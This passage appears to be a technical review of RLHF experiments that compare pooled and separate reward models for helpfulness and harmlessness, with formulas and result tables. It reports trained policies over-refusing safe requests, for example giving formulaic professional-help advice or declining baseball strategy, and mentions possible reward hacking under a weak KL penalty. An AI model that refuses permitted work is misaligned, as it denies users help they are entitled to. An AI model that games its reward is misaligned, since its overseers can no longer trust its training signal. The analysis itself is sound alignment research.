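Meta trained two reward models for the Llama 2 chat models it released in 2023, because it thought a single model might struggle to judge both helpfulness and safety. During policy training, Meta switched between the two scores instead of adding them. Its annotators supplied about 1.4 million comparisons, roughly a third more than were in the largest public dataset Meta listed.

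Each model was trained partly on the other's type of data. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus a sample drawn equally from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, and helpfulness comparisons made up the remaining 10% of the mixture. Meta found that this 10% was especially useful on pairs where both responses were safe. Without it, the safety model might have rewarded needless refusals, as the harmlessness model did on Lee and colleagues' yogurt question.

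| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 71.7% | 75.5% |
| Stanford, forum replies | 65.2% | 80.0% |

Bai and colleagues' single-criterion models scored below chance on the other criterion. Neither model does so here, probably because the two share training data. The helpfulness model scores 1.7 points lower than the other model on Meta's safety pairs and 7 points higher on Meta's helpfulness pairs. Using each model on its own kind of pair would average 63.9% on Meta's tests, compared with 63.0% for the helpfulness model alone.

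Part of even this small difference comes from an extra loss term rather than from separation. Meta trained the safety model with a term that used labels of safe or unsafe. Without it, the model's accuracy on Meta's safety pairs was 63.7%, which would cut its lead over the helpfulness model from 1.7 points to 0.9. The term had a bigger effect on the scores themselves, raising the share of unsafe responses that fell below the midpoint of the scale from 73.0% to 90.4%. This matters to a developer who wants to apply a fixed safety threshold.

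The difference between the models is larger on clear-cut cases than the averages suggest. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response to the other. On safety pairs where they called one response significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the helpfulness model made nearly twice as many mistakes. Where they saw a negligible difference, the figures were 55.3% and 54.5%. This pattern fits the arithmetic of pooled probabilities, which predicts that pooling does the most damage on lopsided pairs. But the helpfulness model is only partly a pooled model, and Meta's results include no reward model trained on all the data, so they don't show how much accuracy a fully pooled model would have lost.

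### What the retention score measures

Held-out pairs from HH-RLHF resemble the training data. Tanwar and Atanasova also tested their models on three public reward-model benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They grouped 17 sets of chat, instruction-following and reasoning tasks under helpfulness and eight sets of safety tasks under harmlessness.

To measure what pooling loses, they introduced a score called behavioural retention. If $C$ is the set of test items a model gets right,

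$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{pooled}} \cap (C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}.$$

A score of 1 means the pooled model is correct on every item that either separate model gets right. The average was 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova concluded that much of what separate models learn doesn't carry over to a pooled one.

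The denominator makes this a very hard test. Suppose two models always disagree about which of two responses is better. On each item, one of them is right, so the denominator includes the whole test and retention equals the pooled model's accuracy. To score 1, the pooled model would have to get every item right, which the two models could match only if someone who already knew the answers chose between them on each item. The two specialists disagree often, and reported retention is close to ordinary accuracy on most of the tests, as a selection of them shows.

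| Test | Harmlessness model | Helpfulness model | Pooled model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, hard | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| MT-Bench, easy | 36.3% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 0.77 |
| Mathematical solutions | 47.5% | 71.6% | 78.9% | 0.85 |
| LLMBar, similar instructions | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% | 0.24 |
| Do Not Answer | 88.7% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 0.33 |
| Dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
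| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% | 0.68 |

LLMBar tests whether a model can recognise which response follows the instruction. On its "similar instructions" set, the pooled model scores only 2 points below the helpfulness model, although its retention of 0.24 suggests a loss of about three-quarters. The helpfulness model's own retention would be between 0.24 and 0.32, depending on how much its correct items overlap with the harmlessness model's.

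The harmlessness model's 74% on that set is also less impressive than it looks. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute it to greater robustness against answers that seem helpful but aren't. But the same model gets 44% on the ordinary LLMBar comparisons and between 16% and 38% on AlpacaEval's three sets, all worse than guessing. It may just give lower scores to fuller, more polished answers, which raises accuracy on a test where the polished answer is designed to be wrong. The retention score penalises the pooled model for not doing the same.

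In raw accuracy, the pooled model is only slightly less accurate than the helpfulness model on the 17 helpfulness sets, averaging 50.3% against 51.3%. It scores lower on 11 sets and higher on six. Its two biggest losses, of about 7 and 6 points, are on MT-Bench sets with 28 and 40 items, so each is a difference of only two or three items. Its biggest gain, of 7 points, is on a set of 447 mathematical solutions. When every item is weighted equally, instead of every set, the pooled model is ahead by 0.1 points.

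The raw accuracies do show a serious loss on safety. On Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and on the dangerous requests from RewardBench, the pooled model is more than 50 points below the harmlessness model and scores the wrong response higher more than half the time. Larger pooled models do better, but the pooled SmolLM2 1.7B still gets only 41% on Do Not Answer and 69% on the RewardBench requests, compared with 92% and 99.7% for its harmlessness counterpart.

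The mixing ratio could account for much of this. Tanwar and Atanasova pooled HH-RLHF without reweighting, so helpfulness comparisons dominated. Bai and colleagues got better average accuracy by multiplying the harmlessness loss by 2 or 3. One would expect a pooled model at the helpful end of the curve to hardly differ from the helpfulness model on helpfulness tasks and to do badly on dangerous requests. Because the experiment used only one ratio, it can't show how much of the lost safety a different mixture would recover, or how much helpfulness it would sacrifice.

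### Refusals of safe and unsafe requests

The pooled model compares best with separate models on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For each prompt, the reward-model version of the test pairs a refusal with an answer. A model that always scores refusals higher gets the unsafe prompts right and the safe ones wrong.

Both separate models come close to such a fixed rule. When safe and unsafe prompts are weighted equally, the harmlessness model averages 52% accuracy, the helpfulness model 51% and the pooled model 75%. Only the pooled model does much to distinguish dangerous requests from those that merely look dangerous.

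A weighted sum of the separate scores could still do well here, but only if the harmlessness model's margin in favour of refusals is larger on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, or the helpfulness model's margin in favour of answers is smaller. Accuracy ignores margins, so these results don't show whether either condition holds, and Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test a sum. Testing one would take little extra work because they have already trained the models.

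On XSTest, increasing the size of the pooled SmolLM2 reward model from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 70% to 98% on unsafe prompts, but only from 66% to 68% on safe ones. The largest model still scores a refusal above a proper answer on about a third of the safe prompts. A policy trained against it might well over-refuse, even though the reward model is too lenient on other dangerous requests.

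### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for a cause inside the networks. For each separate model, they ranked the neurons (the individual units in its hidden layers) by average activation on that criterion's data and selected the top 10%. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness model's accuracy on safety tasks by about 12 points. In the helpfulness model, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised accuracy on safety tasks by about 5.

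The two lists overlapped by about 50%, measured as the neurons on both lists divided by the neurons on either. Lists drawn at random, with the same number of neurons in each layer, overlapped by 30%. The researchers then zeroed groups of neurons in the pooled model:

| Neurons set to zero in the pooled model | Change on safety tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
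| On the harmlessness list only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| On the helpfulness list only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, so some of the difference, but hardly all of it, is due to the number of neurons removed.

In a last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of the shared neurons from each separate model into the pooled one. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On safety tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. They take this as evidence that the criteria compete for the same neurons and that the competition lowers the pooled model's accuracy.

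The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, which shows no clear conflict. On safety tasks, any reward model that sometimes favours refusals and sometimes favours answers should show opposite effects, because it needs neurons that can move the score in either direction. Activations copied from a model that nearly always favours refusals should push those neurons in the opposite direction from activations copied from a model that nearly always favours answers. The experiment locates the neurons that matter for refusals, but it doesn't show that giving each criterion its own neurons would make the pooled model more accurate.

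### One model on both criteria

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 19 existing models judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Some were trained reward models, and others were general language models prompted to judge. The benchmark has about 17,000 pairs, labelled by GPT-4, and covers 37 kinds of helpful task and 12 kinds of harm. Among the top ten models, the rankings on helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that it is hard for one model to judge both well.

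Selecting only the best models can by itself create a negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores. A model with a mediocre helpfulness score can make a top ten based on overall results only if its harmlessness score is high, so it will look like a specialist. Over all 19 models, the pairwise accuracies on the two criteria have a correlation of about +0.7, which suggests that general ability matters more than any trade-off. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on helpfulness and 81.4% on harmlessness, while the weakest model on both scored 56.2% and 54.5%.

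The trade-off among the top models also depends on the test. For the ten models with the highest overall scores, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.1 on plain pairs and about −0.7 on a harder version, where a model has to rank the best response above several others. The 19 models differ in size, training data and design, so these results don't isolate the effect of pooling, but they do show that a single model can be near the top on both criteria.

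### From accuracy to a trained policy

Accuracy is most informative about a policy when it is very low. If a reward model scores the harmful answer above the refusal on most dangerous requests, as the pooled models in Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment did, training a policy against it rewards harmful answers. A gap of one or two points between designs is much harder to interpret. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly the same accuracy but often gave the top score to different responses out of 16.

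Accuracy counts only which response scores higher, but the policy also responds to the size of the gap. A reward model is well calibrated if, among pairs where its scores imply an 80% chance of a win, the favoured response wins 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while pooled models were slightly under-confident, meaning their score gaps were too small. Tanwar and Atanasova similarly found that the pooled model's scores stayed closer to zero even where it ranked the responses correctly. A weaker KL penalty compensates if all the gaps shrink by the same factor, but no change to the penalty can do so if they shrink most on the clear-cut pairs.

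Zeng and colleagues measured calibration error as the average difference between predicted and actual win rates. For Llama 2 13B, this error was 0.028 with separate models and 0.056 with a pooled one, although accuracy was nearly the same. They then trained the pooled model with adjusted weights for each dataset in every batch, to limit the influence of preferences peculiar to one dataset. With Llama 2 7B, this reduced calibration error on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from 0.028 to 0.014, while accuracy went from 72.4% to 72.3%.

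To test whether better calibration mattered, they had a language model write four responses to each prompt, used each reward model to pick one, and fine-tuned the language model on each reward model's picks. GPT-4 preferred the results from the better-calibrated reward model in 45% of comparisons and those from the ordinary pooled model in 32%. So two pooled reward models with the same accuracy led to noticeably different policies.

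Better calibration may not explain the result. Zeng and colleagues also measured each policy's perplexity on preferred responses (lower perplexity means the policy predicts the text better). With the better-calibrated reward model, perplexity fell from 16.9 to 12.0 on helpful responses but rose from 8.7 to 10.0 on harmless ones. The new weighting could have moved the policy towards the helpful end of the same frontier, which a single win rate can't distinguish from a real improvement.

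Held-out pairs also come from older models, and a policy in training soon writes better responses than those models did. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on pairs from three stages. It was right on 74% of pairs from their earliest model, 70% of pairs from a stage where a reward model had picked the best of several responses, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Differences between good responses are harder to judge, and a policy learns from these differences late in training.

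Some benchmarks also predict a reward model's performance in use better than others. Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five responses, then scored the picks on outside tests of helpfulness and safety. Their own benchmark's rankings of the reward models correlated positively with these scores, while RewardBench's correlated poorly. RewardBench supplied 17 of the 25 test sets in Tanwar and Atanasova's study, so the study's results are a weak guide to how policies trained on those reward models would behave.

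A reward model that ranks both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs well can still produce a policy that favors one goal over the other. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Scores on harmlessness prompts were at the top of the range seen in the comparison data, while scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range. The researchers thought that refusing was easier to learn than being useful. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which changes the policy but not the reward model's measured accuracy.

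## Assistants trained with one reward signal or two

A reward model's accuracy is only indirect evidence about the assistant it will produce. Several experiments have gone further and trained whole policies.

### Anthropic's pooled policies

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained some policies against a pooled reward model and others against a model fitted to helpfulness comparisons alone. They plotted the policies' Elo ratings from crowdworkers for helpfulness against those for harmlessness. The helpfulness-only policies were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, while the pooled policies were much less harmful and still very helpful. A policy can evidently learn when to help and when to refuse from a single reward signal. The plot includes no policy trained on separate reward models, so it can't show whether two signals would have worked better.

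Fresh data also improved the ratings. About once a week, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons between responses from their newest models, then retrained the reward model and the policy. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies. They also ran controlled experiments at a fixed dataset size to make sure that the gain didn't come only from having more data. Researchers who collect new responses every round for only one design could easily mistake this effect for a benefit of separate rewards.

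Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model may have made it harder for Anthropic to stop its policies from giving formulaic advice to seek professional help. A pooled model has no separate harmlessness score to cap or down-weight, so Bai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts instead. With separate scores, a developer could also stop rewarding extra harmlessness once the policy is safe enough, which Safe RLHF does automatically.

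Anthropic's policies had up to 52 billion parameters, whereas Safe RLHF used a model with 7 billion. This difference may matter, because Anthropic's training lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised the zero-shot scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could be misleading.

### How Safe RLHF separates the signals

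Annotators for Dai and colleagues first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model $C$. In its training pairs, $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response, and the label $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

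$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The first part puts the two responses in the right order. The second gives each response's cost the correct sign, and it follows from the same Bradley–Terry model. If a borderline response $y_0$ has a cost of exactly zero, the chance that a harmful response $y$ ranks as more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(x,y))$, and the chance that $y_0$ ranks as more harmful than a safe response $y$ is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Both expressions equal $\sigma(s\,C(x,y))$, so each safety label works like an extra comparison with $y_0$.

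These labels make the threshold much more accurate. The first round's cost model correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe. A version trained on the rankings alone classified 55.4% correctly, which is close to guessing, since about half the responses in that round's pairs were unsafe.

Ideally, every response would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues couldn't guarantee that for every possible response, so they limited the average instead:

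$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

A limit on the average cost lets many very safe responses offset a few harmful ones. Raising $d$ adds a safety margin. The average cost had to be at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the later rounds.

A multiplier $\mu$ sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward. After each update of the policy, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier by the rule

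$$\ln\mu_{k+1} = \ln\mu_k + \alpha\,\mu_k\,J_C,$$

with a moving average of recent costs as its estimate of $J_C$. In the first round, $\alpha$ was 0.01 and $\mu$ started at 1. An average cost two points over the limit would raise a multiplier of 1 by about 2% in one step, and a multiplier of 5 by about 10%. Once the average cost falls below the limit, $\mu$ starts to shrink and helpfulness regains weight.

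The appendix of Dai and colleagues shows how they kept a growing multiplier from weakening the KL penalty. They subtracted half the penalty from the reward, added the other half to the cost, and divided the combined objective by $1+\mu$. Written out, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the divergence, the objective is

$$\frac{\big(R-\tfrac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)-\mu\big(C+\tfrac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)}{1+\mu} = \frac{R-\mu C}{1+\mu}-\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

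The effective penalty is half the nominal coefficient, whatever the multiplier.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. In each round they sampled responses from the latest policy, had them labelled, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the policy and added the prompts that had worked.

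The labelled pairs show how the policy changed.

| Round | Both responses safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 (41%) | 4,837 (15%) | 13,687 (44%) |
| 2 | 18,786 (62%) | 5,398 (18%) | 6,339 (21%) |
| 3 | 27,639 (83%) | 3,688 (11%) | 1,973 (6%) |

On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of responses from the final, third-round policy. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and both preferred the final policy for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The table converts the final policy's Elo leads over Alpaca-7B into implied win rates.

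| Judge | Helpfulness lead | Implied win rate | Harmlessness lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |
| Crowdworkers | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |

Dai and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as almost consistent. That is a fair description of the harmlessness ratings, but the helpfulness leads differ by 119 points between the two sets.

GPT-4's instructions also mixed helpfulness into the harmlessness judgement. It was told to favour the response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and to look for more helpful information in responses that were already safe. A refusal with useful advice could therefore beat a bare refusal on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues wrote the evaluation prompts mainly to test safety, drawing on the 14 categories of harm, public datasets and their own attacks. They report no separate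 test of over-refusal.

The gains are large enough that none of this casts doubt on them, but they can only be attributed to the procedure as a whole. Each round also measured KL divergence from the previous round's policy instead of from Alpaca-7B, so the policy could move further from Alpaca-7B with every round. An additional loss term rewarded the policy for still predicting Alpaca's training examples, and its weight fell from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

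In one attack, the first-round policy was asked about the ideal murder weapon. It declined to answer, compared concealed knives with semi-automatic guns, and then declined again. The third-round policy refused without suggesting weapons. Dai and colleagues treat such partly harmful refusals as a stage on the way to a policy that is both helpful and harmless.

### One overall preference against separate labels

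To test the value of separating helpfulness from harmlessness, Dai and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall preference on each pair of first-round responses. They fitted one reward model to these labels and used it to train a policy with PPO. GPT-4 evaluated the result, without human raters, and rated the policy notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its gain in harmlessness was much smaller than the Safe RLHF policy's.

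The overall labels were lower in quality. Annotators agreed with each other less often on them than on the separate questions, and when the researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but, on average, fewer than 80% of the overall ones. They normally required 90% before accepting a batch, so the pooled reward model probably learned from labels that would have failed the standard for the separate ones. Part of the difference may come from how annotators were prepared, since both annotation guides the researchers describe are for the separate scheme. One covers the categories of harm, and the other explains how ranking for helpfulness differs from ranking for harmlessness.

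The overall labels also contained less information about safety. Only 15% of first-round pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response. When both responses are safe, an overall preference presumably follows helpfulness. When both are unsafe, as in 44% of the pairs, the annotator has to choose between two harmful answers. Ji and colleagues print such a pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which both responses explain how to break into a government database. The reward model couldn't learn from an overall preference between them that both were unacceptable, but the safety labels mark both as harmful.

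This may explain much of the pooled policy's weak gain in harmlessness. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness again improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The cost model seems to need rankings as well as safety labels, and the pooled model was trained on neither safety labels nor rankings for harmlessness alone. A pooled model trained on all the separate labels would have had both kinds of data.

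KL divergence is another possible explanation. The preprint lists settings for the Safe RLHF runs but not for the pooled one. Its formula for ordinary RLHF applies the whole KL coefficient, whereas Safe RLHF in effect applies half. If both used the first round's value of 0.1, the penalties were 0.1 for the pooled policy and 0.05 for the policy trained with separate reward models. In the ideal case, halving the penalty squares the odds between two responses, so a policy that would have favoured the higher-scoring response by 4 to 1 would favour it by 16 to 1. Equal coefficients therefore wouldn't have penalised the two designs equally, but this doesn't establish which policy moved further from its reference model, because the scale of the scores also matters.

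The comparison gives a developer a decent reason to collect safety labels and ask annotators separate questions. It is much weaker evidence for training two reward models, because the pooled run also had fewer and noisier labels, and its whole curve was based on a single trained policy.

### Seven fixed weights against an adaptive one

Dai and colleagues' other comparison tests ways to combine separate scores and does not include pooling. Every policy used the same kind of reward model and cost model. Seven policies trained on $R-\mu C$ with a fixed $\mu$, while Safe RLHF adjusted $\mu$ during training. GPT-4 judged all of them against Alpaca-7B.

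Unlike the Safe RLHF objective, the formula for the fixed-weight reward doesn't divide by $1+\mu$. If those runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.1 and no other rescaling, their effective KL penalties varied widely.

| Fixed $\mu$ | Helpfulness share of the weight | Effective KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.099 | Helpfulness at harmlessness's expense |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.067 | Helpfulness at harmlessness's expense |
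| 1 | 50% | 0.050 | Better balanced, but behind Safe RLHF |
| 2 | 33% | 0.033 | Better balanced, but behind Safe RLHF |
| 5 | 17% | 0.017 | Harmlessness at helpfulness's expense |
| 10 | 9% | 0.009 | Harmlessness at helpfulness's expense |
| 100 | 1% | 0.001 | Harmlessness at helpfulness's expense |

The run at $\mu = 100$ would have had almost no KL penalty, so its lopsided result could be due as much to reward hacking as to its weights. The run at $\mu = 1$ is the most informative of the seven because its effective penalty would equal Safe RLHF's, and the adaptive policy still did better.

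Even so, the result doesn't refute the convexity argument that some fixed weight can match any adaptive policy under ideal training. The helpfulness share drops from 67% to 50% to 33% between neighbouring runs, so a weight in between could have done better. The argument also concerns the reward and cost models' scores, and GPT-4's verdicts may not match those scores. Dai and colleagues could have tested the adaptive method more directly by restarting from Alpaca-7B with $\mu$ fixed at the value it reached at the end of the Safe RLHF run. If that policy had also fallen short of Safe RLHF, the changing weight would probably have been the reason.

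### Single and separate labels on three starting models

The PKU-SafeRLHF paper repeats the comparison of overall and separate labels with better controls. Its three starting models are versions of Alpaca based on successive generations of Llama, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From each, Ji and colleagues trained one policy with ordinary RLHF on overall preferences and another with Safe RLHF on separate labels. Annotators gave both kinds of label to the same pairs of responses. The two methods also used the same dataset size, number of passes, learning rates, KL coefficient and random seed.

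Each cell in the table shows the trained policy's win rate against its own starting model, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. The first column of results comes from Safe RLHF on the older BeaverTails data.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, overall preference | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
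| Alpaca 2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF data, separate labels gave the higher win rate in all six comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points on helpfulness and 3.8 on harmlessness. For Alpaca 2, the share of harmlessness comparisons that the policy failed to win fell by nearly half, from 11.4% to 6%.

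These results differ from those of Dai and colleagues, whose pooled policy fell short on harmlessness. With Alpaca 1, presumably the same starting model they used, separate labels improved helpfulness by 5.9 points but harmlessness by only 0.4. One possible reason is that annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF gave their overall preferences after each response had been marked for safety and severity of harm. If they took those marks into account, their overall labels would have carried more safety information than those in Dai and colleagues' test. GPT-4 also assisted the annotators, which may have made the labels more consistent.

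The guidelines help explain how a policy can improve on both criteria at once. On helpfulness, they rank a refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice above a curt refusal, even when the user asked how to hurt someone with sulphuric acid. In an example about bribing an official, a response that warned against bribery and suggested consulting a lawyer beat bribery instructions on both criteria. A policy can learn to write such refusals without losing much helpfulness.

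Safe RLHF still differed in having an extra network, an adaptive multiplier and separate safety labels. Both designs used a KL coefficient of 0.02, but if the training code split the penalty as Dai and colleagues did, Safe RLHF's effective coefficient was 0.01. Each win rate comes from one policy and one random seed, and the paper doesn't name the judge. All six win-rate differences are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but a systematic advantage such as a weaker KL penalty would also produce this pattern.

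The quality of the data appears to matter at least as much as the number of signals. Policies trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's overall preferences beat their starting models more often than policies trained on BeaverTails' separate labels, on both criteria and for all three models. The average advantage was 5.9 points on helpfulness and 12.3 on harmlessness, though the harmlessness advantage would be about 6 points without one poor result with Alpaca 2. A developer with old separate labels might gain more from collecting good overall preferences than from refining how the old labels are used to train a policy.

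### Rules as the second signal

A separate safety signal doesn't have to come from a reward model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI that scores responses against written rules. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. The total reward is

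$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $\phi_i$ is one of these probabilities, or a probability derived from several of them, and $w_i$ is its weight.

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. Whenever response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,a)\big),$$

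which reaches zero once $a$ leads by at least one point. The helpfulness score is part of $R_{\text{total}}$, so the fitted weights compensate for whatever the helpfulness model already prefers. This avoids having to guess how many points of safety are worth a point of helpfulness. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and the only human labels are on 518 responses that the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts.

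The baseline was a pooled reward model. Experienced annotators rated sets of four responses to the same safety prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues added the resulting comparisons to their helpfulness data, and these made up about 1% of the combined data. They trained a third policy on helpfulness data alone.

The table shows results for the largest policies, which were comparable in size to GPT-4. Members of the research team made the human judgements without knowing which model had written each response. The researchers took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

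| Reward | Safe responses, human judges | Safe requests answered, human judges | Safe responses on WildChat, Llama Guard 2 | XSTest requests answered, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Pooled with human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 99.5% |

The pooled policy refused even to discuss strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The policy with rules answered far more of the safe requests, but on WildChat 4.8% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the pooled policy.

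Mu and colleagues summarise the human results with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the pooled model. Neither policy is better on both rates. In a weighted average of the two human-judged rates, the pooled policy would score higher if safety had more than about 82% of the weight. A different amount of safety data might also have given the pooled policy a better balance. The researchers tried one smaller amount, 518 responses, on a medium-sized policy. That policy was slightly less safe and refused more than the one trained on all the human safety data.

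The medium-sized policies include a more revealing test, in which Mu and colleagues added the rules to the pooled reward model as well. Each cell gives the share of safe responses, then the share of safe requests answered. (The paper's appendix appears to swap these two headings, so the order here follows its text and its results for the largest policies.)

| Underlying reward model | Without rules | With rules |
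|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% / 95.6% | 94.5% / 93.7% |
| Pooled with human safety data | 99.3% / 75.3% | 96.2% / 91.7% |

With the rules in place, the choice of underlying model made little difference, with F1 scores of 94.1 and 93.9, well within the margin of error. This suggests that mixing safety comparisons into the reward model did no lasting damage, since such damage should have made the rules work noticeably worse. It also suggests that the rules supplied something that training on the human safety data had not.

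Mu and colleagues automatically labelled every safety prompt as one to answer, refuse firmly or refuse gently, and used different rules for each group. The labels therefore supplied the standard for each prompt, which a pooled model or an ordinary weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores would have to infer from the text. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones on only 85% of the prompts marked for an answer and 90% of those marked for a firm refusal. Even so, the automatic labels gave the rule-based reward an advantage that has little to do with whether the signals are separate.

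Both designs used the same reinforcement-learning prompts but different data for the initial fine-tuning. The baseline learned from ideal responses that annotators had chosen or written, and the rule-based policy learned from synthetic ones. The medium-sized models were similarly safe after fine-tuning, with the baseline answering 88.7% of the safe requests and the rule-based policy 90.0%. During reinforcement learning, the baseline's rate fell to 75.3% and the rule-based policy's rose to 93.7%, so most of the final gap came from the reward. These automatic scores are somewhat circular, since they rely on the same kind of rules used in training. But human judgements of the largest policies show a similar gap in over-refusal, so circularity is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

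A data problem can easily look like a pooling problem, as an earlier version of the baseline shows. The first policy trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had been asked for varied responses, but only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal marked as bad. Across the safety data, refusals marked as good outnumbered those marked as bad three to one, which was enough to make the reward model score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers replaced some of the bad responses to safe prompts with refusals, retrained the reward model, and used the corrected version for all the results above.

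A separate harmlessness model trained on the same comparisons would have had the same imbalance in its training data, without the other 99% of the data to counteract it. The developers could have reduced that model's weight, but it would still have rewarded the wrong responses. The mix of prompts also mattered, as it did with Anthropic's stock replies. Mu and colleagues kept the rules the same while varying the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

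### The missing test on identical labels

None of these experiments compared a pooled reward model with a pair of separate ones using the same labels and the same total number of parameters. Later research with the same data doesn't necessarily make this comparison either. In July 2026, Xie and colleagues still used Alpaca-7B and a 10,000-sample version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

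PKU-SafeRLHF already contains the data needed for a matched test. A researcher could fit one reward model with about 14 billion parameters to both sets of rankings, use the safety labels in an extra loss term, and repeat this at several mixing ratios. They could then compare each resulting policy with Safe RLHF policies at equal KL divergence. The larger reward model would need more memory than the usual one, but the policies are small. Ji and colleagues chose 7- and 8-billion-parameter models partly because a single machine with eight GPUs can train them.

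## Experiments on combining two separate scores

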